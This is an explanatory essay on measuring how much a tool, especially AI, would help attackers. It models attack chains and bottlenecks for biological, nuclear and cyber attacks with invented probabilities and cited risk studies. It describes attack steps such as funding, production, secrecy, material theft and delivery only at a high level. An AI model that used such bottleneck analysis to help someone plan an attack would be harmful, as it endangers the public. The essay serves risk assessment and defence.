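# Using bottlenecks to judge how much a new tool would help attackers

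## What is uplift, and why look for the hardest steps?

Uplift is how much more an attacker can achieve with a tool than without it. The word comes up most often in debates about artificial intelligence and biological weapons, but the idea applies equally to a laboratory technique or a piece of hacking software. Analysts estimating uplift start with the steps that make up the attacker's project. A weapons project or a large cyberattack succeeds only if every step does, and most attempts fail at a few hard steps. A bottleneck is a step so hard for a given attacker that it largely decides whether the project succeeds.

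In an imaginary project, a small group of amateurs has to complete five steps: draw up a plan, pay for premises and equipment, make a product that works, keep everything secret, and deliver the product to its target. Nine in ten groups that reach a step get past it, except at production, where only one in twenty does. Of 1,000 groups that set out, 900 finish a plan, 810 find the money, about 40 make a working product, and 33 succeed after the losses at the last two steps.

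Suppose the groups get one of two tools. The first writes such good plans that no group fails at planning. If nothing else changes, the number of successes rises from 33 to 36. The second coaches the groups through production, so that one in four gets past that step instead of one in twenty. The number of successes then rises from 33 to 164.

Someone who inspected the output of either tool would find information about carrying out an attack, and could fairly call it dangerous. The planning tool might look worse, since it lays out the entire attack on a page. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) argues that current safety testing of AI models relies on the same kind of inspection. Testers try to get a model to produce harmful content and stop once it does. They rarely find out what a user could do with the content, or what a motivated person could have managed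 with an ordinary web search.

### Compared with what?

The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) defines uplift, for AI and biology, as the measurable increase in a person's ability to cause harm with an AI system's help, compared to what that person could do without it. Most of the difficulty is in establishing what the person could do without it. The word *uplift* also presupposes that the tool helps, which a study should test. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends a longer wording: the effect of a named system, on a named outcome, for a named population, compared with a named alternative. The same tool's uplift varies with the outcome, the population and the alternative.

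The alternative, or baseline, is what the attacker could do with the tools already available, such as the internet, textbooks and older software. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) presents a framework built around this comparison for AI models that anyone can download. Its central term is marginal risk, the additional risk to society from such models relative to existing technology or some other reference point. For example, a language model can give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, but so can the internet. Two researchers can reach opposite conclusions about the model's risk if only one of them accounts for what was already available. Kapoor and colleagues reviewed seven earlier studies of misuse and judged the risk analysis incomplete in six. They added that this did not make the studies wrong, only insufficient on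 their own to show an increased risk.

They worked through two cases. They found that the marginal risk from automated discovery of software flaws was low, because attackers had long had automated tools and defenders could use the new ones too. They found considerable marginal risk from faked sexual images of real people, since the new models let non-experts produce images of a specific person and existing defences did little to stop them. They based the first finding on the models of early 2024 and assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, so that finding does not carry over to later models.

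Marginal risk is broader than uplift because it also accounts for defences. A tool may help a fraudster write much better emails but add little risk if filters catch the emails whoever wrote them. The AI industry has adopted the term. *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, reserves special attention for models that do more than substitute for similarly effective existing tools.

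A baseline also needs a date. Suppose four tools appear in successive years, and each raises an attacker's chance of success by half over the one before. Each looks like a modest improvement on its predecessor, but the chance of success with the fourth is more than three times what it was with the first. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) calls this the "shifting goalpost" problem, and reports that some developers avoid it by fixing the baseline in a particular year, while others compare with whatever is currently available. With a fixed year, though, the comparison gradually stops reflecting the choices a real attacker has. A single number cannot show both how much the latest release added and how much has changed since the fixed year.

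The outcome a trial measures matters as much. According to the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, controlled trials have shown that people with modest scientific training produce significantly stronger plans for acquiring biological weapons when they have a leading AI model. These trials measured uplift in the quality of plans. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) warns that the gap between describing a dangerous design and executing it is large, especially for people without relevant expertise. In the imaginary project, a trial that graded plans would have given the first tool a top score.

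Once the outcome has been chosen, there is still more than one way to calculate uplift. Vaccaro and colleagues propose dividing assisted performance by unassisted performance. This ratio shows whose performance has changed most, but it is a poor guide to how many more attacks to expect. A beginner who goes from one chance in 1,000 to one in 100 has an uplift of ten, while an expert who goes from 20 in 100 to 40 in 100 has an uplift of two. Yet over 1,000 attempts by each group, the tool adds nine successes among the beginners and 200 among the experts. The ratio is also undefined when the unassisted chance is zero. Vaccaro and colleagues treat that case as a warning flag, because the tool has enabled someone to do what they couldn't do at all before.

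### Technical and operational steps

Analysts sort steps into technical and operational ones. Technical steps, such as getting a production process to give the same result twice, depend on knowledge, skill, materials or equipment to make something work. Operational steps, such as renting a building without making the landlord curious, depend on money, recruitment, planning, secrecy, logistics or delivery.

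Tests of AI models have focused more on the technical side of weapons development. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a pandemic-preparedness non-profit, describes the operational side as less well understood. This gap matters because a general-purpose assistant can help with operational work too. A model that gave no help with laboratory work could still be very useful to a group whose main problem was logistics.

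Technical and operational steps also affect each other. Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, notes that the difficulty of coordinating large teams in secret limited the Soviet and Iraqi biological weapons programmes. If software and laboratory robots did the work of many scientists, a covert programme would need fewer people who might reveal it. The technical tools would make an operational step easier, which an assessment of the quality of the science alone would miss.

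### A bottleneck belongs to an attacker

*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and other researchers at Google DeepMind, 2025) defines a bottleneck as a point in an attack that presents significant difficulty for the attacker, and so a better opportunity for the defender to disrupt it. The definition doesn't specify which attacker, and that choice can entirely change which steps count as bottlenecks. The table below compares the amateurs from the imaginary project with a skilled scientist working alone and a large organisation with its own scientists. All the figures are invented, and each of the first five rows gives the number who get past a step out of every 100 who reach it.

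| Step | Amateur group | Skilled individual | Large organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Pay for premises and equipment | 90 | 5 | 95 |
| Make a working product | 5 | 80 | 80 |
| Keep it secret | 90 | 95 | 5 |
| Deliver | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Successes in 1,000 attempts | 33 | 31 | 31 |
| Successes if one in four amateurs, and all the others, get past production | 164 | 38 | 38 |

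The three attackers begin with almost the same chance of success. Lack of money stops the individual. The organisation has money, but too many people know what it is doing. A production coach that multiplies the amateurs' successes by five increases the other two attackers' successes by less than a quarter, even on the generous assumption that it makes production certain for them. Cheaper equipment would help the individual a great deal but would hardly help the organisation.

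A step can also be hard without being a bottleneck, if attackers can get around it. An attacker who can steal the product doesn't need to make it. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) notes that a bottleneck in a biological attack protects less if attackers can take another route.

### More attackers, or more dangerous ones

So far, only the number of successes has changed, while the harm from each success has stayed the same. A tool could instead make the finished product ten times as destructive without changing any figure in the table, and counting successes would then show no uplift.

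Sandbrink separated these two effects for AI and biology. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, might put existing capabilities within reach of more people. Biological design tools, which learn from biological data and help to design proteins and other molecules, might raise the ceiling on what the most sophisticated actors can do. Together, the two would give more people access to that higher ceiling. He described the risks as largely speculative at the time. His distinction between the effects has held up better than his pairing of each effect with one type of software. He already expected language models to make design tools easier to use, and Transformer reports that Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience expects AI agents to run a suite of specialised biological tools for users within a few years.

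How much the first effect matters depends on how many people want to do harm, which no test of a tool can measure. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, worries that many malicious but otherwise average people may be held back only by a lack of ability. On the other side, Transformer points out that the United States alone produces nearly 10,000 doctorates in biological and biomedical sciences a year, yet biological attacks remain extremely rare. This suggests that few trained biologists want to carry out such attacks, but it is weaker evidence about everyone else. Years of scientific training may filter out the sort of person Amodei has in mind, and a tool that replaced the training would also remove that filter.

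The second effect can occur without any new attackers. A small improvement for a state programme or an expert group could matter more than a large one for beginners if it increased the worst harm that programme or group could cause.

### The method in five moves

To apply these ideas, analysts define the threat model, list the attacker's steps, rate how hard each one is, assess which ones the tool makes easier, and estimate how the outcome changes.

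A threat model specifies an attacker, their resources, their method and the harm they intend. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) deliberately uses a single narrow one, individuals or very small groups who engineer a virus to cause an epidemic, and leaves state programmes and other kinds of attack to separate analyses. A narrow model is useful because averaging the three columns of the table above would describe no real attacker and would hide all three bottlenecks.

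The attack chain is the list of steps from first intention to harm. For cyberattacks, Rodriguez and colleagues adapted a seven-step chain that security teams already used, which runs from scouting the target to the attacker's final actions inside it. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) describes a typical chain for biology that begins earlier, with a malicious or misguided intention, and ends with release. The starting point matters because a chain that began with laboratory work would leave out any effect AI has on how many groups decide to try. Sandbrink suggests that AI assistance could make a laboratory feat look more achievable and so tempt more groups to attempt it.

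Rating the steps requires the most judgment. Rodriguez and colleagues considered how much time, effort and knowledge each step takes and how easily an attacker can repeat it against many targets. They drew on records of real incidents and on experts' estimates of how demanding each step is relative to the others. They acknowledge that the resulting numbers are subjective and depend on context.

The tool itself comes in only at the fourth move. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* describes "bottleneck assessments", which test whether an AI model has the specific abilities that experts believe would remove a bottleneck. If the model lacks them, the bottleneck would remain even if everyone had the model. That inference depends on the experts having chosen the right bottleneck, and the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that a model that fails the test may still help in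 ways nobody tested. An attacker might also get past a step by combining two models with complementary strengths, even if neither would be enough alone.

Finally, the analyst estimates how much easing these steps would change the outcome. Which outcome to measure depends on the threat model. For a rare catastrophe, Righetti estimates the yearly chance of an epidemic and the expected deaths. For cyberattacks, which happen all the time, Rodriguez and colleagues propose scoring how much a model cuts the attacker's costs. In both cases, testing the tool supplies only some of the inputs. The rest, including the number of people who would try, come from history and expert judgement, so two analysts who agree about what a tool can do may still disagree widely about the risk.

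## How does easing one step change the chance that the whole project succeeds?

If every step has to succeed, the chance of completing a project is the product of the chances at its steps:

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

P is the chance that the whole project succeeds, and each p is the chance that an attacker who reaches a step gets past it. The amateurs in the imaginary project had real trouble only with production. Suppose another group also finds secrecy and delivery hard. Its values of p are 0.9 for planning, 0.8 for money, 0.05 for production, 0.5 for secrecy and 0.6 for delivery. Multiplying them gives a P of 0.0108, or about one success in 93 attempts.

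If a tool changes one step's chance of success from p to q and leaves the other steps alone, it multiplies the whole project's chance of success by q/p. Since q cannot exceed 1, this factor is at most 1/p. A tool that raised the group's chance of getting enough money from 0.8 to 1 would multiply the project's chance by 1.25. A tool that raised the chance of successful production from 0.05 to 0.8 would multiply it by 16.

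| Step | Chance of getting past it | Project's chance if a tool perfects this step | The same, if production has already risen to 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | 0.9 | 1.2% | 19.2% |
| Money | 0.8 | 1.35% | 21.6% |
| Production | 0.05 | 21.6% | 21.6% |
| Secrecy | 0.5 | 2.16% | 34.6% |
| Delivery | 0.6 | 1.8% | 28.8% |
| No step perfected | – | 1.08% | 17.3% |

Once production has risen to 0.8, secrecy is the bottleneck. Perfect secrecy doubles the group's chance of success in both columns, but this adds about one percentage point when production is at 0.05 and 17 when it is at 0.8. An analyst who tested a secrecy tool while production was still at 0.05 could reasonably have called it unimportant, but that finding would be out of date as soon as somebody released a good production tool.

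The steps don't have to be independent for the multiplication to work, as long as each figure is the chance of success among attackers who completed the earlier steps. Independence matters when the figures come from separate tests of each step, or when an analyst assumes that easing one step leaves the chances at the others unchanged. The model also allows only one try at each step and one route to the goal, though real attackers often have more of both.

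### Repeated tries

Suppose the group can try production ten times, with a 5% chance of success each time, regardless of earlier results. The chance that all ten tries fail is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so the group gets past production about 40% of the time. Production is still its hardest step, but only by a small margin. The group's chance of completing the project rises from 1.08% to 8.7% without any new tool.

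Retries also change how much a tool helps. Doubling the chance of success on each try, from 5% to 10%, doubles the overall chance for a group that tries once. For a group that tries ten times, it raises the chance of getting past production from 40% to 65%, which is about 1.6 times as high. A tool that left the chance per try at 5% but let the group make twenty tries instead of ten would help almost as much, raising the chance to 64%. An experiment that allows each participant one try would overstate the relative gain from better advice for an attacker who can try many times, and it would not measure the benefit of speed.

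All of this assumes that the tries are independent, and often they are not. A group that fails because it has misunderstood something will probably fail the same way again. Suppose one group in twenty has the necessary understanding and always succeeds, while the other nineteen never do. Then 5% of groups succeed on the first try, as before, but still only 5% have succeeded after ten. Working faster wouldn't help the other nineteen, but a tool that supplied the missing understanding would help them a great deal. The first-try success rate can be the same whether or not repeated tries help, so it can't be used to tell the two cases apart.

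Repeated tries also add risk and delay. Olvera, in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, an essay from the Golden Gate Institute for AI, points out that testing in biology brings both, and that a secret laboratory cannot call a repair technician without risking exposure. If every failed try carried a 5% chance that somebody noticed the group and stopped it, ten tries would give the group a 33% chance of getting past production instead of 40%. Some steps allow no second try, such as secrecy, where a failure usually ends the project.

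### Other routes

Suppose the group also has a 30% chance of stealing the finished product, so it no longer has to make it. If nothing else changes, the whole project has a 6.5% chance of success if the group steals the product, compared with 1.08% if the group makes it. A tool that raised the chance of making the product from 5% to 25% would not help a group that picks the better route, even if the tool looked impressive in a test, because stealing would still be more likely to succeed. Both routes require secrecy and delivery, so a tool that made either of those easier would help the group whichever route it took.

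### Attackers of mixed skill

So far every attacker has had the same chances. Suppose instead that one group in ten is expert, with an 80% chance of passing each of five steps, and that the other nine are amateurs, with a 10% chance at each. An analyst who tested a fresh sample of groups at each step would find an average success rate of 17%. Multiplying the five averages gives 0.014%, or one success in about 7,000 attempts. The true figure is 3.3%, about 230 times higher, because almost all of the successes come from the experts, and an expert group that gets past one step will probably get past the next.

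A tool that raises the amateurs' chance of success at one step from 10% to 50% would roughly triple the average at that step, from 17% to 53%, and therefore the product of the averages. Actual successes would rise by only about 0.1%, because the amateurs would still have a 10% chance at each of the other four steps. A different tool might help only the experts, raising their chance at one step from 80% to 96%. The average would barely move, from 17% to 18.6%, but successes would rise by a fifth. Multiplying averages therefore understates the existing danger and can also make the less dangerous tool look more dangerous.

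Michael Kremer's *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993) uses this kind of multiplication to model production. The title refers to the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, even though thousands of other parts were sound. In Kremer's model, a firm makes its product through a series of tasks, each worker has a skill between 0 and 1, and expected output is proportional to all the skills multiplied together. A skill of 0.95 can mean a 95% chance of doing the task properly, or work that always preserves 95% of the product's value. Kremer assumed that a firm cannot replace one good worker with several poor ones, which is similar to ruling out the retries described above.

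In this model, the value of improving one worker depends on how good all the others are. Similarly, a tool that fixes one weakness is most useful to attackers who have few other weaknesses. Raising the chance of success at production from 0.05 to 0.8 adds about 16 percentage points to the overall chance of success for the group in the table. For a group with a 50% chance at each of the other four steps, the same improvement adds fewer than five points, although both groups become sixteen times as likely to succeed.

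Kremer also showed why skilled workers would end up working together. Take four workers, two with a skill of 0.9 and two with 0.3, who must work in pairs. If workers of equal skill pair up, the pairs produce 0.81 and 0.09, for a total of 0.90. If each strong worker takes a weak partner, both pairs produce 0.27, for a total of 0.54. To the extent that attackers sort themselves this way, a few strong groups will account for most successes, as in the example of the experts and amateurs. Covert groups probably sort less than firms do because they have to recruit people they trust.

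### The number of attempts

The risk to society depends on how many attempts people make as well as on P, the chance that each attempt succeeds. With N similar attempts, the expected number of successes is N × P, and the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − P)ᴺ if the attempts are independent.

If each attempt has a 1.08% chance of success, ten attempts give a 10% chance of at least one success. The tool that raises production's chance of success to 0.8 increases this to 85%. Each attempt is then sixteen times as likely to succeed, but at least one success in ten attempts is only about eight times as likely. Over 100 attempts, the chance of at least one success is already 66% without the tool, so no tool could multiply it by more than about 1.5. The expected number of successes is sixteen times higher with the tool, however many attempts there are. An analyst who measures the chance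 of a single catastrophe can therefore report very different uplift from one who counts attacks, even for the same tool.

A tool can also increase N, the number of attempts. Doubling N doubles the expected number of successes, even if every step stays as hard as it was.

### Seven steps at even odds

Olvera uses the product rule to argue that AI is unlikely to put biological weapons within reach of unskilled people. If each of seven steps has a 50% chance of working, the chance that all of them work is less than 1%. Olvera concludes that the overall odds will remain extremely low even if a language model helps with some steps.

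The arithmetic is right, since 0.5⁷ is 0.78%. But if a model raises the chance of success at three of the seven steps from 50% to 90%, each improvement multiplies the total by 1.8, and the three together multiply it by 5.8, to 4.6%. Any one amateur will still almost certainly fail, as Olvera says, but if 1,000 tried, about 46 would succeed instead of about eight. For a rare disaster, that relative gain may matter most, even though the chance of success stays low.

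Olvera's argument is stronger when it rests on which steps AI can ease. Olvera lists sourcing, assembling DNA, growing a live organism, stabilising it, testing and deployment as steps that are often difficult, and argues that AI helps substantially only with sourcing because the others depend on physical work and practised skill. If that is so, and each step really has a 50% chance, AI can at most double the chance that the whole project succeeds, to 1.6%. The disagreement is then about how many steps a model eases and by how much, and multiplying probabilities can't settle that.

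The example also leaves out bottlenecks. Each step in it has a 50% chance, so improving one step can at most double the total chance of success. The steps in real projects rarely have equal chances. If six steps had an 80% chance each and one had a 3% chance, the total would be almost the same, at 0.79%, but a tool that eased the hard step could raise it more than thirtyfold.

The number of steps, seven, is also the analyst's choice. Another analyst could split each step in two, give each of the fourteen a 50% chance of success, and get an overall chance of 0.006% without any new information about the project. To describe the same project, each of the fourteen smaller steps would need a chance of about 71%. The chances assigned to steps mean little unless they account for how finely the analyst has divided the project.

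### Twenty barriers or three

Scholars of nuclear terrorism have for years estimated the chance of an attack by multiplying the probabilities of its steps, and their estimates differ widely. Writing for the Cato Institute, a Washington think tank, the political scientist John Mueller describes difficult hurdles that a group would have to clear in sequence, including obtaining nuclear material, assembling a skilled and loyal team, keeping the work secret for months or years, and moving the finished weapon to its target. Kwok, in a University of Ottawa paper, counts twenty steps in Mueller's argument and traces them to the work of Michael Levi. Completing the whole series can be nearly impossible even if every step is possible.

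If an attacker had even odds of passing each of twenty barriers, the whole project would have about a one in a million chance of success. If the odds at each barrier were one in three, the overall chance would be one in 3.5 billion, close to the one in three billion that Downes and Hobbs (2017), in *Nuclear terrorism and virtual risk*, attribute to Mueller.

Bunn (2006), in *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism*, multiplied far fewer numbers. An attempt has to obtain a bomb or the material for one, turn what it obtains into a working weapon, and deliver and detonate it. Bunn allowed four routes to the material and gave each a chance that a group would choose it and a chance that it would then work:

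- theft by outsiders, chosen 20% of the time and successful 20% of the time
- theft by insiders, 30% and 30%
- purchase on a black market, 30% and 20%
- supply by a state, 20% and 5%

An attempt has a 20% chance of obtaining material, averaged over the routes. Bunn put the chance of making a working weapon at 40% and of delivering and detonating it at 70%, so each attempt has a 5.6% chance of ending in a nuclear explosion. If the world has two capable groups and each has a 30% chance of making an attempt in a given year, the risk is 3.4% a year and 29% over ten years.

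Bunn offered these numbers as one plausible set and invited readers to substitute their own. The three to six known attempts to acquire nuclear material in fifteen years would suggest a yearly chance of 10% to 20% for each group, and Bunn chose 30% to allow for undetected attempts. The 20% success rate on the black market is harder to defend, because none of the known cases of stolen material seems to have involved a real buyer. Bunn conceded that the figure might look too high. Downes and Hobbs object that the evidence about terrorist buyers comes from only two groups, al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, neither of which obtained any material.

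Closing one of the four routes reduces the chance of obtaining material by less if groups switch to the others. If a defender made theft by insiders impossible and groups still chose it 30% of the time, the chance of obtaining material would fall from 20% to 11%. If those groups instead spread themselves over the other three routes in the existing proportions, it would fall only to about 16%. Groups must make and deliver the weapon whichever route they take, so halving the chance of success at either step halves the chance that the whole project succeeds.

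A chance per attempt is easy to confuse with a chance per year. In one of Bunn's examples, a counterterrorism policy removes a fifth of the groups and cuts the success of the rest by 40%. The article reports that the ten-year risk falls from 29% to 9.4%, but its calculation applies the 40% cut to the yearly figure of 3.4% instead of the 5.6% chance for each attempt. With the correct figure, the risk falls to about 15%, which is half the original risk rather than a third.

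Fourteen years later, Bunn (2020) ran the same model with a pessimistic and an optimistic set of inputs in the lecture slides *The danger of nuclear terrorism and what can be done about it*. In the table below, the chance of obtaining material combines the four routes, and the chance per attempt follows from the inputs.

| | 2006 example | 2020, pessimistic | 2020, optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capable groups | 2 | 2 | 1 |
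| Yearly chance that each makes an attempt | 30% | 30% | 10% |
| Chance of obtaining material | 20% | 19% | 10% |
| Chance of making a working weapon | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Chance of delivering and detonating it | 70% | 70% | 40% |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 5.6% | 5.3% | 0.78% |
| Risk over ten years | 29% | 27% | 0.78% |

Each input in the optimistic set is within a factor of three of its pessimistic counterpart, but the ten-year risks differ by a factor of 35 because small differences compound, just as small chances do. Two experts could therefore reach incompatible views of the danger from inputs that both would consider reasonable.

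### Why the estimates are so far apart

Part of the gap between the highest and lowest estimates comes from mixing units. Downes and Hobbs report that expert estimates of the annual risk run from one in three billion to more than one in two. They take the upper figure from Graham Allison of Harvard, but in 2004 Allison called an attack on America more likely than not over the coming decade, and even odds over a decade are only about 7% a year. The lower figure, from Mueller's multiplication, is a chance per attempt, so it equals the annual risk only if there is one attempt a year. Bunn's comparable figure is 5.6%, which is still about 200 million times higher than Mueller's.

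Most of the remaining difference comes from the number of steps and the chance assigned to each. Twenty barriers give an overall chance of 5.6% only if a group's average chance of getting past each is 87%. Bunn's three steps give one in 3.5 billion only if its average chance at each is about one in 1,500. Neither author would accept the other's version. Someone who thinks about twenty things that could go wrong will tend to give each a substantial chance of going wrong, while someone who asks whether a capable group could build a weapon once it had the material may not think of all twenty.

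Using the same one-in-three chance for every barrier is hard to justify. A group that has already found trustworthy experts, bought off insiders and stayed hidden for a year is no longer an average group, so its chance at the next barrier should be better than its chance at the first. Many of the barriers also depend on the same few qualities, such as competence, money and loyalty, so they resemble the five steps that the expert groups tended to pass together. Mueller's list is a good reason to think that success is unlikely, but one in three billion is far too precise. Bunn's 40% for building a weapon has the opposite weakness, because it combines many tasks into a single judgement and the model includes no way to check whether that judgement allowed for all of them.

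The historical record is only modest evidence about which estimate is right. No terrorist group has set off a nuclear weapon in the twenty years since Bunn's article. The chance of that was about 50% if the 29% estimate was right for both decades, and about 98% under the optimistic inputs. The record therefore favours the optimistic inputs by roughly two to one, which is little compared with the 35-fold gap between the estimates. It helps even less in choosing between the optimistic inputs and Mueller's estimate, since both lead us to expect no attack.

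In *Using Murphy's Law Against Nuclear Terrorists*, a review of Levi's *On Nuclear Terrorism* (2007), Potter explains that Levi treats defence as a system. A plot fails if any one of its steps is stopped, so several mediocre defences can be strong together. For example, four independent layers that each stop 30% of attempts would let only 24% through. Levi's "Murphy's Law of Nuclear Terrorism" is that whatever can go wrong for the terrorist might well go wrong, and a defender who knows how a plot can fail can make some of those failures more likely.

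Levi used cocaine smuggling to illustrate the value of defences that stop only some attempts. Potter cites American government estimates that a cocaine shipment leaving South America for the United States in 2004 had between a 35% and a 70% chance of arriving. Drug smugglers can accept those odds because they send many shipments, but a group with a single load of nuclear material gets one try and might well not accept them. Levi adds that many terrorist organisations appear to be cautious about operations that may fail, even when their members are willing to die. Making a step harder can therefore reduce the number of attempts as well as the chance that each one succeeds.

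Multiplying probabilities across layers of defence assumes independence, just as multiplying them across an attacker's steps does. Bunn warns in slides that security failures are not independent, because an intelligent adversary looks for the weakest site and plans to defeat the main defence and its backup together. An attacker who has bribed the right insider may get through several layers at once, and the 24% would then be too low. This is less of a problem for Levi's approach than for a single multiplied figure, because the approach covers many kinds of plot and does not depend on one number being right.

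Downes and Hobbs conclude that the likelihood of nuclear terrorism can't be meaningfully quantified, because there are no past cases to estimate it from. They still find models like Bunn's useful for showing exactly where two analysts disagree, and therefore what to research further.

Estimates of uplift are less exposed to this problem than estimates of risk. If a tool doubled a group's chance at one step and changed nothing else, Mueller and Bunn would both have to agree that it doubled the overall chance of success, because the terms they disagree about cancel out. If the tool instead eased a whole area of work, the way they divide the project would matter again. Doubling the chance at one of Bunn's three steps would double the overall chance of success, from 5.6% to 11.2%. The same area of work might contain five of Mueller's twenty barriers, and doubling the chance at all five would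 multiply the overall chance by 32, though it would still be only about one in 100 million.

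## How do analysts work out which steps are hardest?

The product rule is only as accurate as the probabilities an analyst puts into it. Analysts estimate those probabilities from past cases, incident records, exercises and expert judgement.

Past cases show how real groups coped with money, secrecy and quarrels as well as with science, but there are few cases of biological attacks to study. *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI on the Deliberate Biological Threat Landscape* (2024) cites three attacks or attempts, the most recent in 2001. Also, if a group never made a working product, its history doesn't show how hard delivery would have been, so analysts tend to know least about the last steps.

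The Google DeepMind researchers could draw on incident records because cyberattacks are common enough to count. But counts can mislead when attackers of different skill prefer different methods. *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) gives an invented example with two kinds of attack and two kinds of attacker. The table shows how many attempts succeeded.

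| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Elite attackers | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary attackers | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All attackers | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Attack B is easier than attack A for both kinds of attacker, but it looks four times as hard in the bottom row because ordinary attackers make nearly all the attempts at it. If the defender strengthened its protection against A and the attackers switched to B, each group's success rate would roughly double. Sorting the records by type of attacker would show that B is easier, but investigators may not know how skilled an attacker was.

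In an exercise, people attempt a step, or a harmless substitute for it, while researchers measure how well they do. Exercises can cover things that no attacker has yet tried. However, *Towards Risk Analysis* argues that nobody should create dangerous organisms just to measure a risk, and that specialists probably wouldn't agree on which substitutes are close enough to the real step.

A comparison can easily make a new tool look better than it is. In one biological engineering study, a machine-learning method produced a nearly 29-fold improvement over a traditional one, but the team had spent more than a year developing the machine-learning method. A fairer test would have given the traditional method an extra year of attempts. The version that did best on the study's first task also did worst on a very similar second task, so a study with only one task could have reached opposite conclusions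 about the tool, depending on which task it used.

### Asking experts

Analysts fill the remaining gaps with expert judgement. In a formal elicitation, they describe a threat model, ask specialists how likely the attacker is to get past each step, and combine the answers. The specialists may answer with probabilities or with ratings of low, medium or high.

*Towards Risk Analysis* illustrates the simpler kind with a six-step biological attack chain. It rates the time, cost, knowledge and resources that each step demands, and the safeguards in the way. It rates forming the intention, making a plan and finding biological data as easy. It rates making the physical organism and testing it as hard in every respect, and releasing it as somewhere in between. The ratings are only illustrative, but they imply that help with the physical steps would matter more than help with planning.

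Ratings like these are easy to collect but can hide large changes. If "low" covers every chance below 10%, a tool could raise the chance of success at a step from one in 1,000 to one in 20, making the whole project fifty times as likely to succeed, without changing the rating.

How far analysts should trust experts depends on the question. Brown and Cox cite research by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, which they summarise as showing that experts predict the actions of nations, combatants and political leaders slightly worse than random guessing would. That is a serious problem for anyone who asks experts which target a group will choose. The finding is less relevant to a scientist's estimate of how often a beginner would fail at a laboratory task, because the scientist has probably watched beginners fail at it. But few scientists have seen anyone attempt the same task in secret and without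 help from colleagues.

### Four factors and a ranking

In the 2010s the US Department of Defense asked the National Academies, which advise the American government on science, how much it should worry about synthetic biology, the engineering of organisms to give them new or altered functions. The committee that wrote the National Academies' *Biodefense in the Age of Synthetic Biology* (2018) assessed each possible misuse on four factors:

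- usability of the technology, meaning how mature and accessible the science is
- usability as a weapon, which covers production, delivery, the number of likely casualties and how predictable the result would be
- requirements of actors, meaning the expertise and resources an attacker would need
- potential for mitigation, meaning what defenders could do before or after an attack

The committee discussed twelve capabilities in these terms, without assigning probabilities, and then ranked them against one another in five levels of concern. Human gene drives were the only capability in the lowest level. A gene drive is a genetic change engineered so that nearly all of a carrier's offspring inherit it, instead of about half. To harm a population this way, an attacker would have to wait generations for the change to spread. Even if every carrier had two children and both inherited the change,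 one carrier would have only 1,024 descendants carrying it in the tenth generation, some 250 years later. A tool that made the genetic engineering trivial would not shorten this wait, which is the bottleneck.

A capability can rank high without being easy to use. Two of the three capabilities in the top level were there because the technology was usable, but the third was there mainly because it was so new that defenders might struggle to respond. The overall rank combines the attacker's difficulties with the defender's, so an analyst looking for bottlenecks has to examine each factor separately.

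A relative ranking can also miss changes that affect every capability on the list. If they all became ten times easier, the order might stay the same. The ranking helps a government decide where to spend a fixed budget, but not whether to increase it.

The committee described its ranking as a snapshot and tried to identify what would make it out of date. For most of the capabilities, it named the main constraints and paired each one with developments to monitor. For instance, it paired gaps in scientific knowledge with research that would fill them. The committee also marked the developments it expected commercial demand to drive. These are likely to arrive sooner because companies will pay for them whether or not any attacker wants them.

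This pairing is probably the most useful part of the framework for judging a new tool, because an analyst can check whether the tool does anything on the list. The check is incomplete, however. The committee noted that some methods, such as trying huge numbers of variants, may get past a constraint with less explicit knowledge, and an analyst watching only for advances in understanding would miss them.

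### Applying the framework to AI

The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) describes biological engineering as an idea followed by a repeating cycle, in which researchers design something, build it, test it and learn from the result. The report's committee found that AI tools trained on biological data helped most with coming up with ideas and designs, and also helped researchers learn from data. The tools did not necessarily make it easier to turn a design on a screen into a physical product, a step the committee called a significant bottleneck.

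How much uplift tools gave in design depended on what the user wanted to design. Tools could already design simple molecules, including toxins, though the committee expected any resulting harm to be local. They could predict only to a limited extent how changes to an existing pathogen would affect it. No tool could design a new virus from scratch, and the committee knew of no data that could train one to do so. The 2018 committee had ranked the creation of new pathogens near the bottom because they were hard to design and make. The 2025 committee thought that a tool able to design a virus would bring the most significant uplift of the three kinds of design, so a capability that ranks low today can still be the most important one to monitor.

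The National Academies stated in one passage that the capabilities of AI biological models do not affect the bottleneck in physical production. This is hard to reconcile with another finding in the same chapter, that AI tools can filter designs and so reduce laboratory testing to a potentially manageable amount. A design tool can ease a physical step by reducing how much work it requires. For example, if a tool cuts the number of versions a laboratory has to build and test from 100 to ten, each test is as difficult as before, but a small group may now be able to complete all of them.

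The committee left out general chatbots, so its findings don't settle whether a chatbot could coach a beginner through laboratory work. It also mostly left out large-scale production and delivery. It did consider whether future AI agents might reduce an attacker's need for tacit knowledge, which is skill that people gain through practice or from a teacher and that written instructions don't fully convey.

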